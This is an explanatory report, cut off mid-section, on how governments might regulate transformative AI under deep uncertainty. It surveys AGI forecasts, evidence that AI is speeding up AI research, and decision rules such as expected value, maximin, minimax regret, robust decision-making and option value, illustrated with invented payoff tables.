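# Designing regulation when transformative AI and a technological singularity are deeply uncertain

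## What is uncertain about transformative AI, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official powers that governments use to shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Most regulation covers things that already exist and that inspectors can check for faults, such as bridges and medicines. AI regulation also has to address systems that do not exist yet. Some of the people who build AI expect systems within a few years that would change society more than anything since the steam engine, and they want governments to prepare. Others who know the field just as well expect this to take many decades, or think it will not happen.

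Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and grant-maker, proposed this definition in 2016. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that forecasters often quantify it as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. (Language models drafted most of this study for the RAND Corporation, and the researchers checked the text.) For example, if annual growth rose from 3% to 30%, the time an economy takes to double would fall from about 23 years to under three.

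Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, whereas the more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a system's abilities. Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A company could have AGI on its own servers for some time before it had transformative effects outside the company.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

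The technological singularity, a more radical idea, is a hypothesised period in which AI improves itself so fast that forecasts of what follows become unreliable. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" for this in a 1993 essay. He emphasised the problem of prediction, arguing that people living before the event cannot foresee what far greater minds would do after it.

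Good was too quick to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even fully automated research can stall if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the work has to wait for something intelligence can't supply, such as chips.

Economists also use "singularity" for something that would show up in the national accounts. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a radical change in the economy's growth regime that could end in a growth explosion. This need not coincide with rapid improvement in machines, which might happen inside a laboratory while factories and hospitals carried on much as before. Growth might also speed up through ordinary automation, without any runaway machine. When he published in November 2022,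 the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Naudé thought the singularity was still science fiction, though worth an economist's time.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A fire insurer cannot predict which houses will burn, but has long records that show roughly how many will. Decision theorists call this risk, meaning that the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable the outcomes are. This definition comes from robust decision-making, a set of methods planners use to test a reservoir or transport plan against many plausible futures because they do not trust any single forecast.

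The words "or do not agree on" matter a good deal for AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Neither man sounds unsure, but a decision to which both are parties is still deeply uncertain because they disagree.

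Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Governments could ask them for probabilities and average the answers, but few of them would defend the resulting date. Forecasts still have some value, since Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment carry real information about the near future.

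### What exactly is unknown

People who argue about AI "timelines" often mix up several questions. One is the arrival date, which can itself mean several things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it enters widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right.

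The speed of change is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. People dispute which is the better guide to AI, since signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory. They also disagree about how fast the systems themselves will improve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "fast" takeoff as a passage from human-level to superhuman AI that takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expects continuous progress, with world output doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one. That growth would still be far faster than any on record, but officials would see it coming. Others expect bottlenecks to hold superhuman systems back for a decade or more after AI can do all the research.

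The kinds of harm and benefit transformative AI will bring are also uncertain. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's training error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they cannot predict which practical abilities will come with it, as Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) explain in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Kolt and colleagues also expect failures to spread, because many products rely on the same few models and companies are connecting those models to infrastructure and markets. AI could gain dangerous skills in hacking or biology well before it reaches general intelligence. The gains may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is most likely in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and software, with slower progress in messier fields.

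Finally, nobody knows which policies would work. In war games that researchers ran in 2024, players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A better forecast would not by itself show which policies work. For example, a minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows almost nothing about whether a licensing law would lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 30%.

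### What the forecasters are forecasting

Published forecasts give a wide range of dates, in large part because they predict different things. Most of the forecasts below come from the review by Sarma and colleagues, which covers the period up to early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote the forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, offered his as a guess in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*.

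| Forecaster | Target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, publisher of the *AI 2027* scenario | AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Late 2020s to early 2030s (the range for forecasters of this school) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Dean Ball, 2025 | AI that can pursue aims over long periods and learn from experience | 2029 to 2035 |
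| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | About 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, late 2025 | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Comparable to a "technology of the century" |

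Between the two survey rows, the question changed from tasks to labour and the median moved by 69 years. The respondents probably did not have a picture of the future detailed enough to justify that gap, and many were probably improvising, as anyone would. The institute's panel gives no date for AGI, and a "technology of the century" need not amount to an industrial revolution, so its members could agree with much of what either camp believes.

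Nearly all the forecast dates have moved closer. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and its date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues are reassured that separate methods moved in the same direction, and this is some reason for confidence. But a median that shifts by 48 years in a single year was never firmly grounded, and it could shift again.

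Forecasts also have known biases, which do not all push the predicted date in the same direction. Forecasting sites have to choose targets that somebody can verify, which tends to make the targets easier and the dates earlier. The companies with the shortest timelines are often using them to raise money. In the other direction, an analysis of a small dataset of past predictions found that forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked.

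### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Good's loop is the one part of the dispute that researchers can partly measure today. If AI already makes AI research much faster, early dates and fast takeoffs become more believable.

Inconsistent use of the term "recursive self-improvement" makes this uncertainty harder to discuss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Other people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, as two members of Cunningham's team of co-authors complained in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. By that looser definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, but by Anthropic's it may never happen.

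In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research its model Claude does. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human in the loop. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning the AI did at least large chunks of it under close direction. No area the company measured had reached level 5.

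The method calls for some caution because Anthropic's own product graded its contribution. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. An outside auditor might have arrived at a lower or higher figure, but a rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for the grading to explain.

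A bigger difficulty is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Sarma and colleagues note that more automation may now be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. The evidence on pace is weaker. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Self-reports are even less reliable. In METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but there is little reason to think that people have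 become better at judging how much faster they work with them.

Cunningham and colleagues use economics to study the question. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms.

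Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. If the rate of new improvements then rises by more than 1%, growth keeps getting faster with no extra inputs, a self-sustaining acceleration. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress stays exponential. If it rises by less, growth slows toward zero. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found increases well below 1%, which is why those industries need ever more research to keep growing steadily.

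For AI, the authors rewrite the condition as a product of three factors:

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return equals 1. The last factor is estimated at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The middle factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one extra point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

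Actual gains look smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% per point, though the authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would work out to about 4% per point.

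The margin is less secure than it looks. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for one stage of training, and the same paper lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole process. Using the newer estimate without changing the figure for research effort lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as rough and add that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current gain.

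In one comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Several obstacles could slow further progress. New ideas need experiments, which need chips, and the easy gains may go first. Systems may also get very good at scoring on benchmarks without developing the judgement that leads to a breakthrough. The METR note finds none of these obstacles overwhelming and "cannot rule out" a long and rapid acceleration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and places itself on a middle path, in which efficiency grows under human direction and human code review is already the bottleneck. On present evidence, the loop in which AI speeds up AI research exists and is getting stronger, but whether it can sustain itself is unknown.

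### The regulator's dilemma

This leaves governments in a position that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Kolt and colleagues see the same problem in AI, where it may be too late to intervene effectively once people properly understand what the systems can do and what the consequences are. If the largest advances happen inside laboratories, people outside will stay ignorant for even longer. Regulation can also become hard to change. Ball warns that a law fixes in place the guesses of particular people at a particular time.

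The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it, and it would affect even a legislature that knew exactly what it wanted. Four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report was meant to be annual but needed two extra updates before its second edition. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have written thresholds of training computation into statute, and in Ball's judgement those thresholds were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill. In six months, less time than many parliaments take to pass a single act, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

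Sarma and colleagues doubt that watching the evidence and adjusting policy will be enough if AGI arrives as early as the late 2020s, because governments may then have to make their most important decisions before the evidence has settled any of these disputes.

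## How can a policy be chosen when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

A government that has to act before forecasters agree needs a way to choose without their agreement. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this since the 1940s, but the rules often give different answers. None of them is the correct one, and according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), there are at most "reasonable" ways to proceed.

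Most of the rules start from a table of the available policies, the scenarios that could turn out to be true, and a payoff for how well society does under each policy in each scenario. The economist Manski (2026) sets out these inputs, which the decision-maker has to supply, in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The table below is an example for AI. Its payoffs are invented and show only how the rules work.

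| Policy | Plateau | Gradual change | Rapid change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 | 6 | −100 |
| Building capacity | 8 | 5 | −35 |
| Restricting now | −10 | −5 | −20 |

In the first scenario, a plateau, AI barely improves further. In the second, gradual change, it keeps improving at a pace that institutions can follow. In the third, rapid change, it transforms society within a few years. A government can wait, build capacity or restrict now. Waiting means passing no new AI law. Building capacity means hiring experts and gaining powers to inspect AI models, while restricting companies very little. Restricting now means limiting the training of the most powerful models, which deprives society of useful products in the first two scenarios and prevents much of the damage in the third.

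### Expected value

The expected value of a policy is its average payoff, with each scenario weighted by its probability:

*expected value = sum over all scenarios of (probability of the scenario × payoff in that scenario)*

The decision-maker chooses the policy with the highest total value, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Economists have recommended versions of this rule since the 1700s. A personal degree of belief can serve as the probability, so the rule does not require records of past events like a fire insurer's.

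Let *p* be the probability of rapid change, and suppose the remaining probability is split equally between the other two scenarios. The three expected values are then:

- Waiting: 8 − 108*p*
- Building capacity: 6.5 − 41.5*p*
- Restricting now: −7.5 − 12.5*p*

Waiting is the best of the three policies when the probability of rapid change is below about 2.3%, capacity is best from there up to about 48%, and restriction is best above that.

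The middle band is wide enough that officials can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the probability. An official who puts the chance of rapid change at 5% and a colleague who puts it at 40% should both build capacity, so they don't need to settle the number. Robert Lempert, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calls this an "agree on decisions" approach. It doesn't work if one official believes 1% and the other 60%, because the first should wait and the second should restrict. Averaging their estimates gives about 30%, which would mean building capacity, and neither of them wants that.

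### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it in 1950, and it needs no probabilities at all:

*choose the policy with the highest minimum payoff*

The worst payoffs in the table are −100 for waiting, −35 for capacity and −20 for restriction, so a government that uses maximin restricts now. It would do so whether it thought the chance of rapid change was 60% or one in a million.

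Maximin can also base a decision on a trivial difference. Suppose that rapid change would be a disaster whatever the government did, with payoffs of −100, −99.5 and −99. Maximin still leads to restriction, which improves the disaster payoff by one point but loses 20 points if AI plateaus. In their study of infrastructure planning, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) identify this as a main reason planners often prefer to work with regret.

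### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best policy for that scenario would have achieved. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

*regret = best payoff available in the scenario − payoff of the chosen policy in that scenario*

| Policy | Plateau | Gradual change | Rapid change | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
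| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Building capacity | 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Restricting now | 20 | 11 | 0 | 20 |

Capacity has the smallest number in the last column, so this rule leads to capacity, while maximin led to restriction. The two rules also disagree in real economic models. In an example in *Structural models for policy-making* (2021), a planner using maximin and a planner using minimax regret choose opposite policies based on the same estimates.

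The regret rule has some practical advantages. Public bodies often make decisions that are worth a lot of money to particular firms, and a fixed procedure that doesn't use probabilities protects officials from suspicion that they adjusted the odds to favour someone. Britain's electricity grid operator has used the rule in its yearly decisions on which network upgrades to start. Manski and two colleagues applied it to climate policy, where several dozen modelling groups produce different projections and nobody can show which is best. They treated each credible model as possibly right and looked for the emissions policy with the smallest maximum regret. The rule may also do better on average than plain maximin. When Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options with random costs in two scenarios, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4% lower than the 0.343 under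 the maximin-style rule.

But one defect of minimax regret is that adding a losing option can change which of the other policies wins. Suppose a fourth policy is added, a total ban on training large models, with invented payoffs of −60, −50 and −5. Nobody would choose the ban under this rule, because its largest regret is 70. Yet it raises the best available payoff under rapid change to −5, which doubles capacity's largest regret to 30 and leaves restriction's at 20, so the government now chooses restriction instead. A lobbyist who understood this could change the outcome by proposing an extreme policy.

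Minimizing the worst-case loss can also lead to different decisions depending on whether rules are considered separately or together. Suppose each of two independent safety rules costs 3 if AI turns out to be harmless and prevents a loss of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful. An official who considers the rules separately adopts both, because adopting each rule risks a loss of 3 and rejecting it risks a loss of 4. An official who considers them together adopts only one, because that risks a loss of 4, while adopting both risks 6 and adopting neither risks 8.

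Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any smooth rule based on regrets has the first defect, letting a rejected option affect the choice, unless it amounts to using expected value with some set of probabilities. Defenders of expected value have long argued similarly that anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they had probabilities, and might as well state them.

### When capacity helps less

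All of these results depend on how much capacity would help. In the original table, it cuts the damage from rapid change by about two thirds, from −100 to −35. If a well-staffed regulator would still be nearly helpless, so that the damage is −90 instead of −35, the range of probabilities in which expected value favours capacity shrinks to between about 13% and 17%. Capacity's largest regret rises to 70, so minimax regret now favours restriction.

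A smaller change is enough to flip the regret rule, which favours restriction over capacity once capacity's payoff under rapid change falls below −40, five points below the original figure. At −40, expected value still favours capacity for probabilities of rapid change from about 2.4% to 41%. Officials who use the regret rule don't have to agree on probabilities, but in this example they need a very exact estimate of how well their own policy works.

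### Robust decision-making

To choose a policy by expected value, people must first agree on a forecast. When they cannot agree, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, expects either gridlock or a confident plan that fails when the future turns out differently. In robust decision-making, analysts reverse the order by starting with a proposed policy and looking for the conditions under which it would fail. They want a robust policy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

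Researchers at RAND developed much of the method. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes its use for a water agency planning for climate change, and for the question of whether federal terrorism insurance would cost or save taxpayers money. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. List the candidate policies, the uncertain facts that could affect them, and what would count as failure. A water agency might count any future in which it runs short or exceeds its budget.
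2. Build a computer model that links policies to outcomes, and run every policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain facts.
3. Search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common. Analysts use statistical tools to find a short description, such as "rainfall drops and the new reservoir opens late".
4. Change the policy to deal with those conditions, then run it again.

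Each run of the model shows what would follow if certain assumptions were true. The analysts use all the runs together to find out which assumptions matter, not to predict what will happen.

The AI table can serve as a very small model. Suppose analysts vary the probability of rapid change and the share of the damage that capacity would prevent, and count capacity as failing whenever another policy has a higher expected value. At a 20% chance of rapid change, capacity has to prevent about a quarter of the damage to avoid failing. At 40%, it has to prevent nearly three fifths. Officials who think rapid change is fairly likely and expect regulators to be slow would therefore know that capacity is the wrong policy for them.

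The analysts might then revise the policy, for example by writing emergency limits in advance that take effect when signs of rapid change appear. With invented payoffs of 7, 3 and −25, the revised policy has a largest regret of only 5. The analysts would then test this policy too, and would probably find that it fails when the signs appear too late.

Robust decision-making does not produce a single best policy. Some analysts accept a slightly worse result in the expected future in return for less damage if an assumption fails, while others look for policies that never do much worse than the alternatives. Choosing between these approaches depends partly on values, so Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, officials and the public to work through the results together.

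The share of runs in which a policy succeeds depends on which futures the analysts included and how many of each kind, so success in 90% of the runs doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. Treating that share as a probability assumes that all the runs are equally likely, which is the sort of assumption the method was meant to avoid.

### The case for maximin when the worst case is a catastrophe

Lawyers and regulators reached similar ideas through the precautionary principle. In its mild form, the principle holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify ignoring a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies this mild form to cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to show first that it is safe.

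In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong version of the precautionary principle. He argued that nearly every course of action, including regulation, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids risky action would forbid nearly all of them. He has also defended a narrower principle, under which governments take special precautions against catastrophic harm. He argues that people tend to underrate huge losses and that politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money today but bring benefits long after they leave office. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, a poor general rule for regulation. But he sees a place for it when the worst outcomes are terrible and regulators cannot assign probabilities.

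Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that when a technology carries a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the approach with the best worst case. Tokson, a law professor, was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. He notes that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise odds. He argues that AI's risk is nontrivial because most experts in the field put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance that high, depending on how the question was worded, and only one wording produced a majority. Tokson concludes that governments should regulate now,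 and he considered California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

Tokson is right that lacking a probability is no reason to do nothing. His case for maximin is less convincing, because he also argues that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying together the chances that somebody builds AI more capable than people, that it pursues the wrong goals, and that this ends in extinction. If those estimates are good enough to use, a government can use them to calculate expected values. In the original table, capacity has a higher expected value than restriction when the chance of rapid change is 10%. Real extinction would score far below −100, which could change that answer.

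Multiplying probabilities also magnifies their errors. For example, chances of 50%, 40% and 50% multiply to 10%, but if each figure could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could be anything from about 1% to 80%. If the probability of rapid change could fall anywhere in that range, the best option in the table could be waiting, capacity or restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a point about the numbers, even if Tokson has the stronger argument about whether to act.

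The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed stricter conditions for using maximin in 2006. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, must face unacceptable outcomes under the other options, and must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. AI plausibly meets the first two conditions but probably fails the third, since many people would care a great deal about losing new medicines or much faster economic growth.

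### Restriction has worst cases too

Maximin favours regulation only if the worst outcome of regulating is milder than the worst outcome of not regulating. Limits on AI could delay a treatment for the next pandemic, or leave the most powerful systems to a country with weaker safeguards. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), which argues for building capacity while avoiding heavy rules, warns that too much regulation could forfeit the technology's benefits and too little could be disastrous for public safety. Sunstein adds that some technologies offer a small chance of something extraordinarily good, which a regulator who studies only worst cases ignores.

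The example's result changes if we add a scenario in which restrictions on domestic companies let a careless rival take the lead. If the invented payoffs for this scenario are −30 for waiting, −30 for capacity and −120 for restriction, restriction now has the worst outcome in the whole table, and maximin leads to capacity.

Defenders of maximin can accept this and compare the catastrophes on both sides, as Sunstein would want. Tokson himself grants that regulation could be unjustified if the lost benefits outweighed the harms. They can also point out that most proposals are much milder than the restriction in the table. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and it is hard to see how those could have caused a catastrophe. This is a good defence of SB 1047, but it gives little support to maximin, because a rule that has almost no downside in the good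 scenarios and helps in the bad one does well under any method.

### Very small probabilities

Maximin gives a one-in-a-million disaster the same weight as a likely one. At those odds, choosing restriction in the original table lowers expected value by about 15 points to avoid something that will almost certainly never happen. Anderson and Zachary show that expected-value reasoning turns into maximin as risk aversion becomes extreme. The choice then depends only on the worst scenario, provided its probability is above zero.

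Tokson's word "nontrivial" and Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic are both meant to exclude fanciful disasters. Both still require someone to judge whether a risk is likely enough to count. This seems acceptable, because people who could never agree on whether a risk is 5% or 15% may well agree that it is above 1%.

Expected value is also open to this objection. If the loss from waiting were 16 million points instead of 100, a one-in-a-million chance of it would make restriction better than waiting. The objection has limited force for transformative AI in general, because many researchers put the danger at several per cent or more. It applies more strongly to detailed stories about one particular catastrophe, which can be both frightening and very unlikely.

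### Who writes the list of scenarios?

Adding the rival scenario reversed the maximin result, and the rule gives no way to decide whether that scenario belongs in the table. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with a "similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios". Listing more scenarios helps less than one might expect. When planners set a single number, such as the size of a fine, and costs vary fairly smoothly with it, at most two scenarios determine the minimax answer, even if the list has hundreds.

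Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners keep a few core scenarios, surround each with more extreme versions, and limit how likely the extremes can be. Planners then choose the policy with the best expected value under the least favourable probabilities those limits allow. In the original table, suppose everyone accepts a chance of rapid change between 5% and 30%. The lowest expected values are about −24 for waiting, −6 for capacity and −11 for restriction, so planners would choose capacity. A government can use this method without settling on one forecast, and the limits prevent a single extreme scenario from determining the choice.

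Any list of scenarios will omit some that nobody has thought of. Manski says that decision theory does not deal with unlisted possibilities, and asks only that the list be credible. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, considers this the normal condition of AI policy. She uses "great uncertainty" to describe decisions in which several basic elements are unknown, such as the possible outcomes, the options or even the problem itself. She finds four kinds of uncertainty in AI policy: people disagree about what "AI" means, they disagree about where the policy problem begins and ends, governments depend on choices that private companies have yet to make, and nobody knows everything that the systems could turn out to do. Better definitions and more cooperation could reduce some of this uncertainty, but she expects the last kind to persist even as information accumulates.

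Nordström wrote about narrow AI in public services before ChatGPT was released, and her argument applies with more force to transformative AI. One of her remedies is to examine how a problem is framed before trying to solve it. Officials who see AI policy as a race will include the careless rival in the table, while those who see it as product safety will probably leave the rival out. She notes that almost half of the European Union's expert group on AI came from industry, which gives companies a say in how the problem is framed as well as in the rules.

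### Has anyone applied robust decision-making to AI?

Several researchers have recommended this approach, but in published work none appears to have taken it beyond a proposal. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which makes the fullest case, Mengesha argues that AI companies have prepared to prevent disasters but have hardly prepared to respond to them together. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players understood the stakes but stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. He proposes a public register of scenarios in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each record in advance what they would do, so that a public authority could find gaps and conflicts. The proposal is an institutional design, which he does not test with a model.

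*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests the method for deciding which emergency capabilities a government should pay for. Its two criteria are value across many possible futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones, which combines robustness with a little maximin. It also recommends that governments repeat the exercise openly and regularly, so that they do not just prepare for whichever risk is in the news. The closest thing to a plan for an actual model is *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal for software that would generate tens of thousands of futures, including different versions of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and its effects on chip supply. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal also warns that if think tanks all adapted the same model, they might all fail in the same way.

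Other work applies the idea without the computation. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than design policy around one date. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates, but acknowledges that he has not tested it. The AI Futures Project, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. The exercise takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but each story covers only one future, chosen by its writer.

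Simulation has played little part in AI law. The European Union drafted its AI Act with consultations, an impact assessment and legal analysis, but according to *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), it did not simulate how companies would adapt, for example by restructuring to avoid the "high-risk" category. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues that generative AI now makes it efficient to simulate many policy options, but says these simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. Language models could help produce scenarios for robust decision-making, but a scenario's plausibility is not evidence that a law would have the effects it describes.

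Robust decision-making suits problems with deep uncertainty, many possible policies and a simulation good enough to trace what each policy would lead to. AI policy has the first two, but the main obstacle is the lack of such a simulation. A water agency can start from known relationships between rainfall, reservoirs and demand, and vary what it doesn't know. The growth condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived for AI research could help model the speed of progress, but it leaves out regulation and harm. Somebody would still have to specify how licences, inspections or emergency powers change what companies do, and how much damage that prevents.

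## Is it better to regulate early or to wait for evidence?

A government can postpone its decision on whether to regulate, and it may know more by the time it has to choose. The decision rules above leave out this option because they treat regulation as a one-time decision. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much is lost by delaying and on whether anyone learns anything useful in the meantime.

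### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. A government that waits to dam a wild valley can still build the dam if it learns that the valley was nothing special, but if it builds first and then learns that the valley was precious, it can't get the valley back. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. A planner who compares only average benefits leaves out this value and so builds too many dams.

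The same reasoning applies to a new technology. In an invented example, full use of an AI technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if it is, full use also causes an irreversible loss of 200. Society can't give the technology up once everybody uses it, but it can shut down a small trial.

| Plan | Total if safe (90%) | Total if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
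|---|---|---|---|
| Full use from the start | 20 | −180 | 0 |
| Waiting one period, if waiting reveals the danger | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| A trial at one-tenth scale, if only use reveals the danger | 11 | −19 | 8 |

Using the technology fully from the start is worth nothing on average. Waiting is worth 9 if researchers can find out during the first period whether the technology is dangerous, because the government then adopts it only if it is safe.

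But if the danger appears only when people use the technology, waiting has no advantage, because the government learns nothing from it. In the second period it would still face a 10% chance of disaster, with only one period of benefits left. Full use would then be worth −10, so never adopting the technology would be better. A small trial is worth 8. It yields a benefit of 1 in the first period, risks a loss of 20 instead of 200, and shows whether to go ahead.

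Waiting also loses its advantage if laboratory research is unreliable. Suppose the government adopts the technology whenever researchers find no danger, but the researchers might miss it. Waiting then beats the trial only if they would catch the danger at least 95% of the time. Below about 53%, waiting is worse than never adopting the technology. So the argument about timing is largely about where the learning comes from, which is why two economic models of AI regulation give different advice.

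### A model in which time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, since a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

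Every year that passes without a disaster gives people more reason to think that none is coming. With the values Acemoglu and Lensman use, an initial belief of 20% falls to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and to about 3% after 40. A sector should switch when:

*extra output now > chance that the disaster strikes now × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss if stuck*

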